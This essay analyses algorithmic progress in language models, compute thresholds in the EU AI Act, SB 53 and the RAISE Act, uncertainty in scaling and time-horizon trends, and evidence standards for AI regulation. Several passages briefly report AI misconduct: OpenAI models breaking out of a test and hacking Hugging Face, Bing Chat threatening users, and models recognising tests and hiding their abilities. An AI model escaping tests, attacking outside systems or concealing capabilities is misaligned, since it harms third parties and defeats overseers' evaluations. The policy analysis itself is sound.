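The other change whose gain depends on scale is the move from Kaplan's rule for model size to the Chinchilla rule. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain instead of measuring it, using the Chinchilla loss formula to work out how much compute a model of Kaplan's recommended size wastes. The calculated gain is about 1.2 times at 10²⁰ FLOPs, 3.7 times at 1.3 × 10²² and 46 times at 10²⁵. They used DeepMind's rounded constants. With the Epoch AI team's refitted constants, the gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs is about 2.3 times.

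For a model trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, the study's budget for 2023, the total gain is the product of three factors: 352 for replacing LSTMs with transformers sized by Kaplan's rule, 3.7 for the new sizing rule, and 2.6 for innovations whose value the study treats as constant. The product is about 3,360, and the historical estimate is 6.5 times larger. The first two factors, which depend on scale, make up 88% of the total in logarithmic terms. At 10¹⁶ FLOPs, the total gain could be as little as 20 times, less than the 32 times that Moore's law would give in ten years.

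The division into constant and growing gains is only approximate. The exponents of the old and modern transformers differ by 0.004, and Gundlach and colleagues treat them as nearly identical. But extrapolated over a ten-million-fold increase in compute, even that difference would double the modern design's advantage.

### How firm the total is

The largest training runs used about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs, so the estimate for 2023 extrapolates the curves to about 65,000 times as much compute. The November 2025 version gave a total of 6,930, twice the current figure. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the measured losses at 10¹⁶ FLOPs fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. That range includes the historical estimate of 22,000, so there may be no discrepancy left to explain.

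The fitted exponents have 95% confidence intervals of at most ±0.001, but these cover only the scatter of the points around the line. The more serious risk is that the LSTM was poorly tuned. The team swept the learning rate for each design, but kept the LSTM's batch size at 128 sequences and found very little published work on scaling LSTMs to guide the other settings. If those settings suit small LSTMs better than large ones, the LSTM's fitted exponent is too low and the transformer's measured advantage is too large. A two-layer LSTM did worse than the one-layer version at every size, so the baseline was not weak for lack of a second layer.

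Another reason to doubt the estimate of 22,000 is that newer models tend to have both better algorithms and more compute, so a statistical comparison of published models can attribute some of the gains from compute to algorithms. Whitfill argued in 2025 that correcting for this could lower the estimate by a factor of about ten.

Still, the reconciliation explains the original puzzle well. A gain that appears mainly in large models can't show up in experiments on tiny ones, and the measured difference in exponents is enough to produce a gain in the thousands, though the exact total is much less certain. The estimates are closer as annual rates. Spread evenly over eleven years, a 22,000-fold gain is about 2.5 times a year and a 3,360-fold gain about 2.1.

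### A rate that depends on the reference

When a method's advantage over an older one grows with compute, the measured rate of progress depends on which older method is used for comparison. Suppose a company trains a larger mixture-of-experts transformer every year without changing the method. Its efficiency gain over LSTMs would grow by about 63% a year, by Gundlach and colleagues' calculation, while its gain over ordinary transformers would stay at 2 times.

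Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated a faster rate from more recent models. They combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale, on which GPT-4 and GPT-5 are about one unit apart. They then assumed that a model's capability S depends on compute as

S = k ln C + b,

where k is the return to more compute and b is the quality of the algorithms. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k). Leading models gave Δb = 0.297. To estimate k, the team needed models that differed in size but not in method, and had enough data for only three families, all of them Meta's Llama models. The average was 0.168, which gives exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6 times a year.

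That estimate is very uncertain because k is in an exponent. The first two Llama families give 5× and 4× a year, and Llama 3.1 gives 20×. The full range is 1× to 50×. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to leave it out.

The sixfold figure doesn't contradict the 2.1. Gundlach and colleagues measured the loss after pretraining and stopped at 2023, whereas Ho and colleagues measured benchmark scores and included reasoning models, which gain a great deal from reinforcement learning. The later study also assumes that a better algorithm gives the same proportional gain at every scale, which Gundlach and colleagues' experiments contradict. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and had too little data to test the assumption. Their rate is therefore best read as applying to companies that keep increasing their compute. They infer that capability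 would still rise by about 0.3 units a year with compute held fixed, but this inference is weaker because it relies on the untested assumption.

The bias may be small when the comparison covers a short period. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example. A company trains one model with 10²⁵ FLOPs and its successor a year later with 3 × 10²⁵. Matching the successor with the old algorithms would take 10²⁶ FLOPs, so the apparent gain is about 3.3 times. If the new algorithms trained with only 10²⁵ FLOPs match what the old ones do with 2.5 × 10²⁵, the gain at fixed compute is 2.5 times. Davidson guesses that companies measure progress in roughly the first way, but every few months, so compute grows little between measurements and the bias stays small. He asks them to publish the data needed to check this. The bias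 is much larger in a comparison between a modern transformer and an LSTM from 2012, because compute grew enormously in between.

### How three laws use compute

| Law | Compute threshold | Duties above the threshold | Other criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations | Notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | The developer can contest the classification, and the Commission can designate models below the line |
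| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Publish a report on each new model, report critical safety incidents within 15 days | Only developers with revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 10²⁶ operations | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Revenue above $500 million |

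EU law presumes that a general-purpose model above the compute threshold poses systemic risk, though the developer may try to rebut this. California's threshold is part of its definition of a frontier model, so the law's model-specific duties don't apply to a model below it, however capable the model is. Illinois has passed a similar law, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three state laws as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

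Algorithmic progress gradually raises the capability that developers can reach below a fixed compute threshold. If a capability first requires 10²⁶ FLOPs and the requirement falls sixfold a year, developers can reach it with 10²⁵ about 15 months later. The same tenfold drop takes about three years if the requirement falls 2.1-fold a year, and seven months at the top of Ho and colleagues' range.

### The argument over thresholds

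Heim and Koessler made the best-known case for compute thresholds in a 2024 paper on AI regulation. More training compute generally produces a more capable model. The amount is easy to calculate, and outsiders can in principle verify it. Developers can also calculate it before training starts, when there is no finished model to test. Heim and Koessler accept that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk. They want regulators to use it as a first filter to select models for notification and closer examination, and to base any restrictions on what the examination finds.

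Hooker argued the same year, in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, that the thresholds governments have written are likely to fail. Small models regularly outperform larger ones from a year or two earlier. Much of the improvement comes from better data and from extra computation when the model answers a question, which a count of training operations doesn't measure. Hooker also argues that nobody can predict which abilities appear at a given scale, so no number marks the point where models become dangerous. Hooker would prefer thresholds set relative to current models and combined with other measures of risk.

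The two positions are similar in that neither treats compute as a measure of danger, but they differ on how many dangerous models a threshold would miss. A filter that picks out too many models creates some unnecessary paperwork, while a dangerous model that it misses never gets the closer examination that Heim and Koessler rely on.

### Anthropic's statement

In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the leader of OpenAI's 2020 scaling study, reported that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with under 10²⁶ FLOPs (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, quotes the statement as adding that "in many cases they used considerably less". It also reports Anthropic's clarification that the figure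 includes reinforcement learning. The figure is therefore comparable with SB 53's threshold, which also counts reinforcement learning.

The statement is good evidence for Hooker's position on the 10²⁶ threshold, which was meant to pick out frontier models but now misses some of them. Anthropic publishes safety reports on its models anyway, but California's law wouldn't require a less willing company to do so for a model below the threshold.

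It also weakens the claim that outsiders can verify compute. Kaplan says that public estimates for Claude models have typically been too high. Vladimir_Nesov, a commenter in the LessWrong discussion, had estimated that the initial training of the Opus 4 models used about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOPs, but now thinks that several of them used less than 10²⁶. An inspector with access to a company's records could do better, but estimates from prices and chip counts can evidently be off by a factor of several.

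Kaplan's statement does little to show whether Anthropic's models fall below the EU's threshold, because a model can use considerably less than 10²⁶ operations and still use more than 10²⁵, and Kaplan gives no figure for any single model. It also doesn't show that the state laws don't apply to Anthropic. "Most" allows for exceptions, and Vladimir_Nesov guesses that the company's largest models, Mythos and Fable, are above 10²⁶. One such model is enough to make a company a frontier developer in California, with duties for that model. *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, a 2025 press release from SB 53's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, described the bill as aimed at the largest AI companies, and a threshold can identify those companies even if it misses many of their models.

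Compute still matters. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to algorithms but calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

The consequences may be greater for international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters. As backslashN describes it, one such proposal, Plan A, would let researchers publish algorithmic advances because inspectors would watch every cluster large enough to exploit them. If frontier models need less compute than the planners assumed, smaller, unmonitored clusters become dangerous sooner. Vladimir_Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the most dangerous abilities need. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOPs and newer algorithms are three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10²⁶ FLOPs. The original compute and the efficiency gain are both guesses, but a run of that size is hard to hide for now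 because it would occupy about 32,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for three months at 40% of their rated speed.

### Alternatives to a fixed number

The simplest change is to revise the threshold regularly. Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology is to review the law's definitions every year, starting by January 2027, and the European Commission can amend the EU's figure. Whether to raise or lower a threshold depends on its purpose. It has to fall as algorithms improve if it is meant to mark a fixed level of capability, but it has to rise as companies train with more compute if it is meant to single out the few largest models. Ho and colleagues' range of 1 to 50 times a year is too wide to set an automatic schedule for lowering the threshold.

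Revenue is easy to check, and a revenue threshold doesn't become outdated as algorithms improve. But revenue describes the company rather than the model, and a start-up with little revenue could train a dangerous model. The California and New York laws apply the revenue test on top of the compute test, so it narrows their reach and can't bring in a capable model that used less compute. A rule that applied to developers meeting either test would cover more models.

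Capability tests come closest to measuring what regulators care about, but they are expensive and happen after training, when the developer may already be using the model internally. Their results also depend on prompts, on scoring and on whether the model detects that it is being tested. For these reasons, they work better as the second stage that Heim and Koessler describe than as a replacement for the first.

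Pretraining loss is a newer candidate. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories agree on limits based partly on loss, and that each commit not to pass a limit until it can understand and monitor its models well enough. Unlike a compute threshold, a loss limit automatically accounts for better pretraining algorithms, because they lower the loss. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. It doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, which teaches models many of their practical skills. Laboratories would also have to measure it on the same text.

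Changing the compute threshold would not fix every gap in these laws. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California found that the incident didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The reason was probably the kind of harm rather than the amount of training compute, since the law defines a critical safety incident mainly in terms of deaths, injuries and catastrophic risk. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked the state to strengthen it after the hack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

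## How much weight forecasts and policy should put on one regularity

A compute threshold in a law, the planned size of a model and the date in a forecast can all depend on one measured trend. Researchers often publish an uncertainty interval with such a trend, but it usually covers only some of the ways the trend could mislead.

### What an interval leaves out

Any measured trend has three kinds of uncertainty: noise, choices of analysis, and extrapolation. Noise means that another sample of tasks, training runs or random seeds would have given a somewhat different number. Choices of analysis matter because another competent team might have counted parameters differently, started the trend in another year or fitted another curve. Extrapolation is uncertain because a trend can change outside the measured range. Collecting more data of the same kind reduces only the noise.

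Most published intervals cover only noise. Researchers often calculate them by bootstrapping, which means drawing new samples at random from their data, refitting the trend to each and reporting the spread of the results. The spread depends on what they resample. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a later version of METR's original paper on time horizons, gives a doubling time of 207 days with a 95% interval of 166 to 240. METR got this interval by resampling tasks and runs. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of how coding agents affect the software business, extends METR's trend and calculates its interval by resampling the AI models while keeping the tasks fixed. The two intervals therefore cover different noise, and neither allows for a change in the trend.

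METR's team tested how much some of its choices, such as the weighting of tasks, changed the forecast. But the analysis leaves out future changes in the trend and doubts about whether the tasks resemble real work, which the team says in the caption are "responsible for the majority of our uncertainty."

Bootstrapping also can't reveal a badly chosen curve, because every refit uses the same kind of curve. METR estimated a horizon of 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although the model succeeded on almost 60% of tasks that take one to two hours. *How to game the METR plot* attributes this gap to the model's failure on every task of two to four hours, which lowered the whole fitted curve.

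### An exponent and a doubling time

Suppose a laboratory knows the best model size for one compute budget and uses an exponent to work out the best size for 1,000 times as much compute. An error of e in the exponent multiplies the answer by 1,000ᵉ. If the exponent is off by 0.02, about one standard error in the Epoch AI team's refit of the Chinchilla data, the recommended size is off by about 15% (a factor of 1,000^0.02). At a budget like Gopher's, the refitted loss formula implies that this mistake wastes less than 1% of the compute.

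Over the same growth in compute, the rules from OpenAI and DeepMind give model sizes that differ by a factor of 4.9, mostly because the labs used different methods and hardly at all because of noise. A model 4.9 times too large would waste more than half of the compute at Gopher's budget.

Forecasts of when AI agents will handle long tasks are more sensitive to the estimated doubling time. Going from one-hour tasks to 167-hour tasks, about a month of full-time work, takes log₂ 167, or 7.4 doublings. That would take 52 months if task length doubles every seven months, and 30 months if it doubles every four. The table shows how the forecast changes with different estimates of the doubling time.

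| Estimate | Doubling time in days | Months from one hour to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| METR's 2025 paper, models since 2019 | 207 | 50 |
| The same, across its 95% interval | 166 to 240 | 40 to 58 |
| METR's January 2026 tasks, models since 2023 | 131 | 32 |
| The same tasks, models since 2024 | 89 | 22 |
| SWE-bench Verified, in the 2025 paper | about 70 | 17 |

The last three estimates are outside the published interval. The SWE-bench Verified estimate probably overstates the speed of progress, because annotators underestimated how long the easiest tasks take, which makes early models look weaker than they were. But the other two estimates come from METR's own tasks.

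Errors in the starting point matter less. If the best model can already do two-hour tasks, the forecast is too long by one doubling, or seven months at the slower rate and four at the faster one. METR estimates that using ordinary averages for the human times, instead of geometric means, would raise them by about 25%. If this applied equally to all tasks, it would move the date by about two months at the slower rate. A systematic error in the lengths of long tasks matters more, and one of METR's researchers has warned that it could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

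### Errors that machine learning shares with psychology

Many published findings in psychology failed when other researchers repeated the experiments. *The worst of both worlds* (Hullman, Kapoor and colleagues, 2022) compares the causes of these failures with problems in machine learning and finds considerable overlap. In both fields, researchers may decide how to clean their data after seeing the results, use samples that don't represent the cases they care about, and generalise too far.

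Researchers also tend to search for a publishable result, which in psychology usually means a statistically significant one and in machine learning a score that beats the previous best. Suppose a team tries ten versions of a method, none better than the baseline, and the scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point. The best of the ten will beat the baseline's true score by about 1.5 points on average. If the team publishes only that version and doesn't mention the other nine, readers will mistake luck for an improvement. Rerunning the winning version with several new seeds would take little compute and expose the mistake.

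Some claims are almost impossible to refute. If a paper reports that a method scores 85% on a benchmark, testing the method on new questions can't refute this, because nobody has defined the wider set of questions that the benchmark represents. Hullman and colleagues regard such a result as useful to engineers but not as general knowledge.

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) make a related distinction in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*. The claim that loss falls as a power of compute is testable, since the loss could stop falling, but the claim that new abilities will emerge unpredictably isn't, because it doesn't specify which abilities will appear or when. They want researchers to name the abilities in advance. They also think the testable claim is uninteresting without a link between loss and ability. That is a bit harsh, because a laboratory can use a loss curve to choose a model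 size without knowing what the model will be able to do.

### When a regularity deserves more weight

Agreement between teams is worth most when each team collected its own data. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results with a model that better predicted successes and failures on held-out tasks. Their model doesn't use release dates, so it can't have built exponential growth into the horizons. The reanalysis makes the growth more credible as a description of METR's tasks, but it can't show whether other tasks would give the same rate.

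A regularity also deserves more weight if it holds across a reasonable range of analyses. By this standard, a planner can rely more on the Chinchilla exponent than on the recommended number of tokens per parameter, although both come from the same fits.

Predictions made in advance are a stricter test because nobody can adjust the analysis to suit the outcome. Starting from 59 minutes in February 2025, a seven-month doubling time predicts a horizon of about eight hours by November 2026, and a four-month doubling time predicts about 38 hours. METR's November figure was about a work week, so the faster rate was much closer, though the tasks had changed in the meantime. METR's 2025 paper had mentioned a possible faster trend, but with low confidence because it was based on only seven models.

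*The Customer Is the Builder* describes a weaker version of this test. Its researchers fitted the trend to models released before coding agents took off, then compared its predictions with later models' results. The test is useful, but they already knew those results when they designed it. Even registering a plan in advance can't fix an experiment in which the noise is much larger than the effect, as Hullman and colleagues point out.

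Knowing the mechanism behind a trend helps people judge where it might stop. One example is the long dispute about whether a transformer should rescale its signals before or after each layer's main operation. An influential 2019 study found that rescaling before the operation worked better in most settings, but rescaling after it worked better for translation with plenty of data. A theoretical analysis largely settled the dispute in 2020 by showing that rescaling before the operation gives better gradients at the start of training. The advantage is greatest in deep models, where experiments cost the most.

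### Careful small experiments

Two of the researchers who found that only 39% of task scores improve predictably with scale later reached a more hopeful conclusion about loss. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted a scaling law to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters. It predicted the loss of a 268-million-parameter model well. That model is about eight times the size of the largest one used in the fit, and needs roughly 60 times the compute if the data grows in proportion.

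The scaling law became visible only after a lot of tuning. With four random combinations of hyperparameters at each model size, it didn't appear. With 16, it was too noisy to estimate. It became clear at 64 and accurate at 256. Small models are harder to tune because fewer combinations work well. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random tries at the smaller size therefore have only a 28% chance of finding one that good.

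Lourie and colleagues found that the way they counted parameters made little difference to the law. This need not contradict Pearce and Song's explanation of OpenAI's exponent, because the two results concern different quantities. Lourie's team measured how well a curve predicts loss, and Porian and colleagues had already found that a loss curve can look right while the recommended model sizes are badly wrong.

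The team also found a limit to extrapolation. They fitted the law several times, each time to a separate sample of 128 runs. The curves agreed near the data but diverged at larger scales, because each sample gave a different estimate of the irreducible loss.

They then returned to the dispute about rescaling, fitting the law to models of 4 million and 34 million parameters and checking it at 134 million. Rescaling before each operation worked better across these sizes. At much larger sizes, rescaling after each operation eventually did better if the analysis gave each design its own irreducible loss, but not if both shared one. The team already knew the accepted answer, so a dispute that is still open would be a better test. The results also apply only when the training data stays the same. Still, they are good evidence that small experiments can predict loss over about one order of magnitude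 in model size.

### How much evidence to require before regulating

Many people want AI regulation to wait for strong evidence, but their demands differ. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) collected several examples in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, and argued that regulation "must be based on empirical evidence and science." Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had objected to the bill because they saw little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties. Martin Casado, an investor at Andreessen Horowitz, wants to keep existing rules until researchers understand the marginal risk, which is the risk AI adds beyond that of existing computer systems.

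Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors took a narrower position the same year, asking for a high standard of evidence only when policymakers want "highly committal policy." Supporters of this approach also want governments to help produce the missing evidence by encouraging tests before release, requiring companies to disclose more, monitoring harms and protecting outside researchers.

The case for high standards of evidence is mainly that badly designed rules are costly and hard to remove, and that estimates of unprecedented risks have no track record. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue, for example, that estimates of the probability of catastrophe from artificial general intelligence are meaningless because there are no past data to calibrate them.

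One objection is that a lack of accidents is weak evidence about rare disasters. Casper and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded on the tenth. At 95% confidence, nine straight successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 28% per flight. The absence of past data is therefore a reason to distrust a precise estimate of the risk, but not to assume the risk is small.

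Casper and colleagues also argue that waiting can prevent the evidence from appearing, because companies control much of it. Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, and the company never published a report on the causes. Industries have also used demands for proof to delay regulation. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later called such a demand "always a formula for inaction and delay."

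The tobacco comparison has limits. By the mid-1960s, the industry was disputing strong evidence that smoking causes cancer. Comparable evidence doesn't exist yet for some of the most severe AI risks. The history is a good reason to be suspicious when companies demand proof, but it doesn't show that these risks are real.

Casper and colleagues' practical proposal doesn't depend on the comparison. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how developers work. Process rules might require developers to register models, assess risks or report incidents. Scientific uncertainty can justify postponing a substantive rule, but it is a reason to pass process rules sooner, because they produce information. On this view, even a crude compute threshold is acceptable for registration, since the worst result is unnecessary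 paperwork.

That overlooks dangerous models that a crude threshold would miss. Critics also worry that reporting duties will be burdensome and lead to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues reply that large developers have already promised to do much of this work, and that stricter rules would follow only if policymakers found the new information persuasive. Both replies are reasonable, though the first applies less well to small developers.

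Process rules also need to specify what companies report. A benchmark score given without the prompt, number of attempts and length limit could mislead regulators, as such scores have misled researchers.

There is a good deal of agreement on process rules. A year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, which mostly imposes duties of this kind. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which summarizes points of agreement among AI researchers, also recommends that policymakers set up reporting by frontier developers to generate evidence. The harder disagreement is about when to restrict development or release.

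The *International AI Safety Report* (2026), which more than 100 experts helped produce, calls this problem the "evidence dilemma." Acting too early can entrench rules that don't work, while waiting for conclusive evidence can leave society exposed to serious harm. The report makes no policy recommendations. The dilemma is most serious for rules that are expensive and hard to reverse, so the risk of acting too early is a weaker objection to requiring incident reports than to a ban.

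### Why doubt doesn't always favour waiting

An unreliable trend can understate danger as easily as overstate it, though people often treat a weak trend as a reason to expect less danger. Extrapolating from the seven-month doubling time gave too late a date for when models would complete long tasks, and a test that records only complete successes can miss an ability that is improving steadily. In the other direction, memorised answers can make a model look more capable than it is, and a trend can level off. The *International AI Safety Report* says progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically.

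With exponential growth, uncertainty about the rate also raises the average forecast. Suppose the doubling time is equally likely to be four months or seven. After two years, the horizon will have grown by a factor of 64 or about 11, which averages about 37. Using the middle value, 5.5 months, gives a factor of about 21. Adding a third, equally likely case in which progress stops at once lowers the average to about 25, which is still above 21.

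If the danger begins at a particular level of ability, the chance of reaching that level matters more to a decision than the average does. But someone who distrusts the trend still has to explain why the error would probably be in the safe direction.

### Rules that depend less on one number

A rule with several triggers can catch models that a single measure would miss. Suppose a compute threshold and a capability test each miss 20% of the dangerous models, and their errors are independent. A rule that applies when a model meets either condition misses only 4%. If each measure also wrongly flags 10% of harmless models, the combined rule flags 19%. That rate is tolerable for a reporting requirement but may be too high for a restriction on release.

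However, the errors may not be independent. Two capability tests can fail together if a model recognises both as tests and hides what it can do. The *International AI Safety Report* warns that models now more often distinguish tests from real use. Triggers that rely on different kinds of evidence, such as compute, test results and incident reports, are less likely to fail for the same reason.

Scheduled reviews let lawmakers correct a rule when a trend changes, but capabilities can grow a lot between annual reviews. In a year, the time horizon grows about 3.3-fold if it doubles every seven months and eightfold if it doubles every four. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report* reported that coding agents could reliably complete tasks that take a person about half an hour. At the faster rate, that would become four hours by the following February. A law could therefore also require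 a review whenever a new model passes a set level of capability.

Some decisions are sensible across the plausible range of dates, so they don't need an exact forecast. Suppose a government needs two years to build an institute that can test AI agents on month-long tasks, and the best agents can now do one-hour tasks. If it starts now, it finishes six months early on the faster forecast, in which agents can do month-long tasks in 30 months, and 28 months early on the slower one, in which they take 52 months. If it waits a year for better evidence, it finishes six months late on the faster forecast and 16 months early on the slower one. Starting now is safer unless the institute is very expensive or progress is likely to stop.

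A long ban on large training runs could prevent serious harm if progress is fast, but would give up large benefits for little gain if progress stalls. A conditional rule may work better. Lawmakers could agree now on which restrictions would apply if models reached a certain ability, even if they disagree about when that will happen. Such a rule would still need a good test of the ability, and developers would have to run that test early enough to act on the result.
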